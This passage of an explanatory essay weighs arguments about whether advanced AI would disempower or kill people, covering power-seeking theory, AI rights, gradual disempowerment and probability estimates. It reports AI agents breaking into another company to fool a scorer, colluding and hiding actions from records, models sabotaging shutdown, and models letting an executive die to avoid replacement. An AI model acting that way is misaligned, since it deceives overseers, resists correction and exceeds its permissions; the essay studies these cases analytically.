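Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is more successful. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to keep its options open, and an agent that has been switched off has none. In a simplified version, an agent can finish in any of 101 states, and in one of them it is switched off. If each state gets a different reward at random, the switched-off state has only a 1 in 101 chance of getting the highest, so the agent will nearly always prefer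 to stay on.

But training doesn't produce goals at random. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He also suggests that designers could replace the single switched-off state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would then go there and stay. Either the danger is that easy to remove, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

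Turner's theorem therefore gives little reason to expect machines to kill people. Thorstad doesn't show, or claim to show, that advanced AI would be safe. He asks for proof that a wide range of agents would go to extremes, but one such agent would be enough to eliminate people if it were far stronger than everything else. His comparison with people also offers limited comfort. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody has ever offered an unambitious person the universe, so we don't know what that person would do with it.

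### The price of leaving people alone

Even a machine with enormous ambitions might spare people if it cost almost nothing. Some people who want faster AI development argue that superintelligences will ignore the Earth because the solar system is so big. The share of the Sun's output that falls on the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance:

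share = πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A machine that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose only that fraction of its energy.

Yudkowsky answers that being rich doesn't make anyone give things away. He put the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, at $170 billion. The Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 simply because he can afford it; he would have to want to. A machine that did want people to live would need to spare little of the Sun's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a minute fraction of the sunlight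 that reaches the Earth.

Paul Christiano agrees that sparing people would take few resources, but draws the opposite conclusion. In a reply to Soares's essay, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He argued that even a very weak preference about people, for or against, would matter more than so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and showing respect for gods they don't believe in. He thinks minds usually have messy collections of preferences, so it would be surprising if an AI system trained on human writing, and rewarded for treating people well, didn't care about people at all.

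Soares replied that he had meant to explain only what a completely indifferent machine would do. He thinks making a machine care slightly about people, in the right way, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A machine might care about something rather like people and build an improved version, much as people are fond of wolves but have bred some of them into pugs. He also doubted that people would leave a weaker species as it was rather than try to improve it.

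Christiano found this unconvincing, because someone who really wants to help will usually notice if the other party regards the help as murder. In a later exchange, Soares partly came to agree with him, and gave more weight to the possibility that a misaligned AI system would keep people alive but warp them. That would not be elimination, though few people would want it.

Yudkowsky's comparison shows only that great wealth doesn't guarantee generosity. Arnault won't pay for a stranger's lunch, but his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, which is more than a thousandth of $170 billion. Very rich agents do spend far more than a billionth of their wealth on things they have no use for, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny this. The amount of wealth in the solar system therefore doesn't determine whether a machine that controlled it would spend any of it on people.

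Christiano's estimate of what a machine would give up by sparing people applies only once the machine has spread through the solar system. At first, all its factories would be on Earth, alongside people. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines started with as much power as humanity uses now, took it from nuclear reactors, and doubled it every year, their waste heat would reach 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight in about six years. This would heat the planet nearly as strongly as everything people have done to the climate so far. After six more years, the waste heat would be over 60 percent of the absorbed sunlight, and nobody could live on the surface.

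Sparing people in those years would delay the machines. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow them by about a month, which hardly matters to a machine that has the solar system to itself. But if two rival AI systems were each doubling their industry every month, the one that held back for a month to protect farmland would end up half the size of the other. A machine that cared very slightly about people could give up a billionth of its resources for them, but it would be much less likely to accept losing a war.

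Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thought the most likely reason humanity would die was conflict between powerful AI systems. He also thought a fairly weak AI system might kill people during a takeover because it had no safer way to win. He considered it possible but less likely that a completely indifferent machine would kill people for their resources.

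### Trade as an alternative to war

If conflict is the main danger, giving the machines something to lose might prevent it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They think people and capable AI systems with different goals would start out in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides do better if neither attacks than if both do, but each has a reason to attack whatever the other does. People could attack by switching the AI system off or retraining it to have different goals, and the AI system could attack by taking power away from people.

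The numbers here are only an illustration, with the people's result first in each pair.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system holds back, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI system faces the same choice, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

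Salib and Goldstein would change the game by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then work for pay and spend the money on its own goals, and a court would enforce the bargain on both sides. Each small trade leaves both parties better off, and an attack would end the trading. Peace is then in the AI system's interest as long as

t ÷ (1 − d) > G

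where t is what it gains from trade each year, d is how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain now, and G is what it would gain by attacking. With t = 3 and d = 0.9, the future trade is worth 30, so an attack that would bring in 20 isn't worth making.

The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to give the machine good values. Two parties who dislike each other can still do business. But the proposal requires courts strong enough to bind the machine, and a machine that expects people to keep their side of the bargain.

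But by the same formula, the machine could gain more by attacking once people had little to sell. If their work became worth only 1 a year to the machine, future trade would be worth 10, less than an attack that brought in 20. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, but that doesn't guarantee that trading with people is worth more than taking the land they live on. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with the people there but often took their land instead. Soares adds that a capable enough machine could use the materials in a human body to build a better trading partner.

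Owning property might protect people after their work no longer does. Most pensioners have stopped working, but the law generally still protects their savings, partly because everyone else's savings depend on the same law. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that AI systems that needed law to deal with one another would be reluctant to break it to rob people. This is a good reason for people to own shares and land before machines outperform them. Ownership doesn't guarantee protection, though. European settlers kept strict property law among themselves while taking land from people they excluded from it.

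Rights for AI could also lead to one of the outcomes they are meant to prevent. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of mass starvation, the robots had gained legal rights first. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose might well remove a reason for war in the early years, when people still had plenty to offer. Keeping people fed afterwards would require some other arrangement, such as a guaranteed income or land that machines couldn't buy.

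### Owners with no need of a population

If machines stayed obedient, their owners would decide whether to eliminate people. Kaczynski imagined a ruthless elite exterminating everyone else as a burden, but the burden would be small. Giving eight billion people $10 a day each would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a seventh of what the world now produces. If machines multiplied output a hundredfold, the same sum would be about a seventh of 1 percent of output. Owners that rich would save little by killing people, so they would need another motive, such as fear of revolt, a wish for the land, or a belief that the people were worthless.

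Some rulers have acted on that last belief. In 1939 Hitler authorised the killing of disabled people in German institutions, whom Nazi propaganda described as "useless eaters" and a cost to healthy taxpayers. Doctors and their staff gassed about 70,000 people before Hitler ordered a halt in August 1941, after relatives and churchmen had protested. The killing then continued less openly, and historians estimate that about 250,000 people died in all. This is the clearest historical case of a state killing people for being useless. But the savings don't explain it, because other governments with similar hospital bills did nothing of the kind, and the Nazis had an elaborate theory about which lives were worth living.

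In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of tenant families because sheep were more profitable. Most of the landlords had no wish to kill anyone. The evictions fit the redundancy argument better than the German killings do, because profit was the landlords' only motive. Many of the families went to the coast, to the cities or to Canada, where they could sell their labour. People whom nobody needed anywhere would have nowhere to go and no work, so an eviction could kill them.

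Machines would also reduce the need for accomplices, which has limited earlier killers. The German programme needed nurses, drivers and clerks, and news of it spread partly because so many people were involved. An owner with obedient robots would need little human help, so even a few murderous owners could be very dangerous. There is no evidence that any current owner of an AI company wants this.

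### People who would welcome the machines

A few people think it would be good for machines to replace humanity. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark recalls a party where Larry Page, a founder of Google, argued with Elon Musk. Page described digital life as the natural next step in evolution and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for putting people first. Richard Sutton, who later shared the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

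*Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a Mindplex review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, leans towards the same view. The reviewer found perhaps one small mention in the book of his favourite argument for building superintelligence, in a question about whether it would at least be a meaningful death for humanity to "be replaced by something smarter". Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to machine minds as such. According to the review, they write in a footnote that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, should eventually fill the stars, and that there is no need to commit suicide by trying to do it next year.

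Machines could succeed people without killing them. Parents expect their children to outlive them and don't regard this as a disaster. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which Critch and Tsimerman mention among groups that have called for the end of humanity, asks people only to stop having children. People who welcome succession matter here mainly because the last step of the warning is that nothing stops the outcome, and an engineer who thought the machine had a better claim to the future might hesitate to switch it off.

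### What would have to fail

Even a machine with a reason to eliminate people would have to be able to do it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that AI could be dangerous without hatred or consciousness, but argue that extinction needs a separate argument. It would require four stages, each needing its own evidence: an AI system does serious harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and every group of survivors fails to recover. Some survivors might recover, because people live on remote islands as well as in cities, and some adapt after terrible disasters.

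The difficulty of reaching scattered survivors is a good reason to doubt stories in which one bad event leads straight to human extinction. The argument is strongest for accidents and ordinary wars, in which nobody is trying to kill everyone. But a superintelligence that regarded survivors as future rivals would search for them, and if industry overheated the planet, the heat would reach them wherever they were. The argument is therefore more reassuring about human misuse of AI than about the machine that Soares describes.

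### What OpenAI's agents were after

The best evidence about the motives of real AI systems comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the break-in for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, also wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

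Most of the agents that joined the attack did so to learn how an automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. They had already found a way to get the answers to their test, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the permitted method. Cotra had assumed instead that they were trying to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some also disguised their actions in the records of their own work, mostly in small trials.

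This is strong evidence for the modest part of the argument about instrumental goals. Nobody told the agents to seek access to another company's computers, form teams or conceal their actions. They did so because it helped them score higher. In Thorstad's terms, the agents pursued power as well as standing to benefit from it, and they went further than a person with ordinary scruples would have. LeCun's assumption that sensible engineers will build in adequate safeguards also looks weaker, since OpenAI had strong reasons to do so.

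The incident is much weaker evidence that machines would eliminate people. The investigators didn't find that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or to govern anything, and a high score on a test is a limited goal. The agents also didn't behave like the coffee robot. Some volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, and several ended their runs early so that the others could learn from them. Agents that put their own survival or score above everything else wouldn't have done that.

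Their willingness to help one another also raises a worry about LeCun's plan to have one machine guard against another. The plan works only if the guard doesn't side with the machine it is guarding against. These agents weren't told to cooperate, and many worked for the group even when doing so didn't help with their own task. A system trained specifically as a guard might behave quite differently, so these agents' behavior doesn't prove that such guards would fail, but it is a reason to test them.

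Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects AI agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, draw newer models into it, and eventually control the company's work. Her estimate is a personal judgment about how far the agents' ambition, cooperation and deceit had developed, and those are hard to place on a single scale. She doesn't argue that the agents would kill people after a takeover.

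Earlier experiments tested more directly whether models would resist being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. The instruction greatly reduced the sabotage, as LeCun would expect, but didn't stop it entirely. In the same year, Anthropic put leading models in an invented company where an executive planned to replace them, and gave them the chance to cancel an emergency alert and leave him to die. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs, although Anthropic stressed how artificial the scenario was.

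In that scenario, the executive was in danger because he had the power to replace the model. His usefulness to the model was not a factor.

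## Could people lose power without being attacked?

People could lose control of their societies through years of ordinary purchases, hiring decisions and laws, without a war or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. If machines do the work instead, that reason disappears, even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

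### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying. A town has coffee shops because its residents can pay for coffee, and most residents can pay because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

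In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of what the economy produces. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches households, and businesses have less reason to make what households want. Managers also hand over decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment to AI, because a firm that waits for a person to check each decision loses business to a firm that doesn't. Expectations can speed this up. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer of them train as accountants, and firms then have to automate because they can't find enough accountants.

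Governments have needed their people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Harari made this point about soldiers and workers in *Homo Deus*, and Kulveit and colleagues extend it to the police. Even dictators depend on officers who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. A government that got its taxes from AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need much less from the public.

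The argument about culture is less convincing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. They argue that AI systems could keep a harmful belief going without people. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney still needed people to spread it, which they did because they found it fascinating.

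Kulveit and colleagues explain why using one institution to correct another can backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A state income therefore has a drawback, but people without work would be worse off without it, since they would be poor and still have no power.

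### From losing influence to losing food

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's total income only tripled, their share of the economy would fall to about 3 percent of what it had been. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming.

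Relative disempowerment can become absolute if machines outbid people for land and energy and drive up prices, as Moravec and Noah Smith feared. Suppose a household spends a tenth of its income on food. Its income triples, but the price of food rises thirtyfold. Food now costs the household's entire income, and it will go hungry if the price rises any further. Suppliers may also stop making some necessities because human customers have become too small a market to justify the factories.

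People have starved in this way before. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants shipped grain and cattle to England while about a million people died, many because they could not afford food. Few of those who starved could vote. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine, because its government would have to face the voters afterwards. People therefore die of neglect only when they are outbid for what they need to live and their government lets it happen.

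### States that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments might well let people lose power. They say that governments and companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in money and because people can threaten their hold on power. Once powerful organisations have AI that can do all the work, "they will lose their incentives to invest in people".

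A calculation with illustrative figures shows what Drago and Laine mean by an incentive. Suppose a year of college costs the government $10,000 and raises a student's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets $15,000 back and comes out $5,000 ahead. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $10,000, the government gets back $3,000 and loses $7,000. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but Drago and Laine reply that the government would no longer have a financial reason to pay for the school.

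Their main evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their citizens' work. Rulers who can sell oil abroad don't need an educated population to tax. Researchers have found that many such countries have slower growth, more poverty and worse government than countries with more varied economies, a pattern they call the resource curse.

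The results vary widely, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which uses the oil analogy to argue for taxing AI early, therefore wrongly lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

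Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a communist-backed rebellion in his first years in power, and welfare spending helped keep the population on his side. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. This is a good reply, because the sultan needed his subjects not to rebel even though he didn't need their work.

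Norway avoided the resource curse without any threat of revolt. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its people are among the best off in the world. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. This fits a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic escaped the damage. Many of the countries that will use AI most are democracies too. But oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, so Norway still needs its workers, and its example can't show what happens when a democracy stops needing them.

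Scholars also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries as far back as 1800 and reported in 2011 that relying on oil and minerals had not generally made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and began keeping the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on who gets the money. Private companies now collect most of the income from AI, so governments may come to depend on those companies instead of becoming independent of everyone.

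The small Gulf monarchies pose a different problem for the theory. In Qatar, nearly nine residents in ten are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few rights. The state hardly needs its citizens' work, yet it gives them free schooling, free health care and well-paid government jobs. People there have gained much less from being useful than from belonging to the group the rulers regard as their own. But Qatari citizens have little say in how their country is run, so they are a fair example of relative disempowerment.

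Some of the damage in oil states comes from violent swings in the oil price and from civil wars over the wells, and there is no particular reason to expect AI to cause either. But Drago and Laine point out that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and that an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials. AI could replace those people too. The evidence from oil suggests only that a government that doesn't need its people's work may neglect them, and that whether it does depends heavily on the institutions it had beforehand.

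### Votes, shares and loyal machines

Voters might keep control even if nobody needed their work. Roughly a third of US federal spending goes to Social Security and Medicare, mostly for retirees, and few politicians dare to cut either program, because retirees vote.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could keep voting while their votes had less influence, as in Critch and Tsimerman's example of elected leaders who approve whatever an AI adviser recommends. Pensioners also share the electorate with their working children, whose taxes and cooperation the government still needs. No country has yet tested whether people can keep power through votes alone when the government needs nothing else from them.

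Owners could also keep formal control, since shareholders can dismiss managers and could presumably dismiss an AI system. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when an economy is changing fast. The English landed aristocracy was very strong when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats didn't starve, though, and many families kept their houses and a good deal of money. Their decline is evidence that owners can lose influence, but gives little reason to think they would lose everything.

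A more hopeful objection is that AI systems loyal to their users could defend them. An assistant that read a 2,000-page bill overnight and told each voter how it would affect them would make complicated laws much less of a problem. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But good advice doesn't give people bargaining power, just as a lawyer's perfect explanation of an eviction notice doesn't let the tenant stay.

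Loyal AI assistants could even speed the process up, because the best advice to a business whose rivals are automating is usually to automate as well. Each assistant would serve its owner faithfully while the firms together made workers less necessary. The assistants would help more if they could negotiate and monitor an agreement among all the firms to limit automation, though whether the firms would sign it is a political question.

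### Who would resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out most of what societies do when a technology threatens people. He notes that in the paper's account each change reinforces the next, and almost nothing counteracts them. He argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight. He imagines two opposing blocs, one of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and the other of people who have lost their jobs or their autonomy.

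He also doubts that the loss would be global and permanent, because countries differ too much. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and in China the Communist Party keeps tight control of AI. Fear of advanced AI could also cause an upheaval before the machines arrive, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". With AI, though, the prediction might not come true, because frightened people might stop the technology.

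Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt only briefly, and they expect AI-equipped police to make it much harder. Jedlička is right that they move past it too quickly. Governments would have to get through years of strikes, elections and protests before they had such police.

Resistance doesn't always succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI. The studios needed scripts and couldn't yet get good ones from software. The strike supports Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but also Harari's point that strikers have leverage only while somebody needs their work.

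Jedlička asks what would carry a society from each stage to the next, and the other side's best answer is competition. Drago and Laine borrow an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield and the rest of society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. On this view, rulers cannot freely choose how to treat their people, because countries with uncompetitive arrangements lose to those without them. If leaving people out becomes more competitive because of AI, countries that keep people in charge will fall behind.

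Competition between countries has so far left them a lot of room for choice. Denmark taxes and spends far more than the United States as a share of its economy, and it remains rich and independent. How much room would remain depends on how large an advantage a country would gain by removing people from decisions, which nobody has measured. Most democracies could safely refuse a 5 percent advantage, but few could refuse a tenfold one alone. Jedlička doesn't claim to have ruled out disempowerment, and he accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow.

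### Giving power away

People might also hand over power willingly. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026) that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus about superintelligence. Unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions said these employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it could do so safely. The reasoning resembles the case for driverless cars, which is that once a machine clearly makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, requiring a human to decide leads to more deaths.

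Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

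Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and he distinguished AI governing a society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He would slow or stop some automation, for example where it severely disrupted jobs or let AI build more powerful AI without enough supervision.

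Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks concern particular decisions, so they don't contradict his denial. The passage about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered that passage only as one possibility.

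Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't stop the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which consists almost entirely of tasks. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system check forms, then recommend decisions, then make the routine ones, and finally draft the rules because it has the most information about the cases. Each step is a task, and no minister decides that AI should govern. By the end, officials may be unable to explain why a family lost its income.

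A better test is whether people can take back the decisions they delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation by itself is not disempowerment, and becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, but can change the law if they regret it. A country that had let AI run its electricity grid for 20 years, and no longer had engineers who understood the grid, would find it harder to take back control.

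People can also lose power without really consenting, either because nobody asked them or because they give it up seeing no alternative. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for replacing people with machines. The lack of a vote matters more here than it did with the smartphone, because people can give up a smartphone. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a Harvard lecture that much of the industry silently expects AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it good.

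Rival executives have condemned any such handover. Sam Altman called the idea "terrible", and Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went beyond slogans in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the value of their promise depends on where they would set the limit.

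### Signs to look for

Researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure the loss of human influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, and warns that people might notice this loss only after they have given up their authority.

Money is the easiest thing to track. Kulveit and colleagues would track labour's share of the economy, AI's share, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Drago and Laine would track where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If rich democracies came to rely on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, their governments would depend very little on citizens for money. Such reliance would only be a warning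 sign, since Norway's government gets a lot of money from one industry and still answers to its voters.

People could lose power without any change in employment figures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work drifts away from what their human members value, human influence shrinks even though everybody still has a job. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. That figure measures how much work the engineers had delegated, not who decided what to build. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and check whether elections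 and public consultations still change what governments do.

The most direct test of whether people are losing power would be for them to take some decisions back from AI. A tax office could work without its AI system for one week a year and record what its staff could no longer do. If the staff needed three days to recover control the first time but three months a decade later, they would be losing control, however well the system collected taxes.

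## How likely do researchers, forecasters and the public think it is?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate how likely people are to lose power to machines. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke one route to disaster into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He considered AI systems that plan, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best people at things like science, strategy or hacking.

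| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but look good enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
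| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is sensitive to small changes in these estimates. Doubling the probabilities of steps 3 and 5 to 80 percent each raises it to about 21 percent, and halving them to 20 percent lowers it to 1.3 percent. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all six steps and got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent, partly depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Companies now sell AI agents, so a reader today might put the first two steps at 95 percent each, which would raise the original 5 percent to about 9 percent with the other four steps unchanged.

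All six steps could happen without anybody dying, because Carlsmith counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He mentions killing as one way for machines to take power, but they might do it largely by selling useful goods and services. If half of such takeovers killed billions of people, which is roughly Christiano's guess, the chance of that many deaths would be under 3 percent.

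No step in the calculation requires people to have become useless. The calculation also leaves out people who use obedient machines against other people, so the 5 percent does not include the risk from Kaczynski's ruthless elite.

### Too many steps

Splitting a claim into many steps can make it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely like to say that anything is more than 90 percent likely, and six steps at 90 percent each multiply to 53 percent. Splitting the same story into twelve steps at 90 percent each lowers the answer to 28 percent.

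People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Step 5 concerns a world in which machines have already done a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by Carlsmith's reckoning) after people failed to act on smaller warnings. Someone who pictures today's governments responding to the problem for the first time will give that step too low a probability. The conclusion can also be true even if one of the steps is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

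Carlsmith discusses all three problems. He also tested the second version of his argument with only three steps, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to the longer version, and points out that a short argument can hide conditions that must all hold. The objection is a good reason to treat his 5 percent as a low estimate of the danger he describes, but it doesn't show how much higher the right number would be.

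### Asking the researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers on this question dates from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. About 15 percent of those contacted took part. Each participant saw one of three questions about extinction.

| Cause and time limit in the question | People asked | Median | Mean |
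|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected people to survive but permanently lose control to machines could therefore give a high probability, and nobody can separate those answers from answers about extinction.

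The medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet its median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for AI advances in general. Adding a 100-year limit should have lowered the answer, but the median stayed at 5 percent. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But naming a cause seems to make a disaster easier to imagine, and a difference between 5 and 10 percent may reflect the wording more than the researchers' knowledge of AI.

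The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. The low response rate could also have skewed the results, since worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. If the majority who didn't reply would have answered 1 percent on average, the mean for the first question would fall from 16 percent to a little over 3 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and they might have been just as worried as those who replied.

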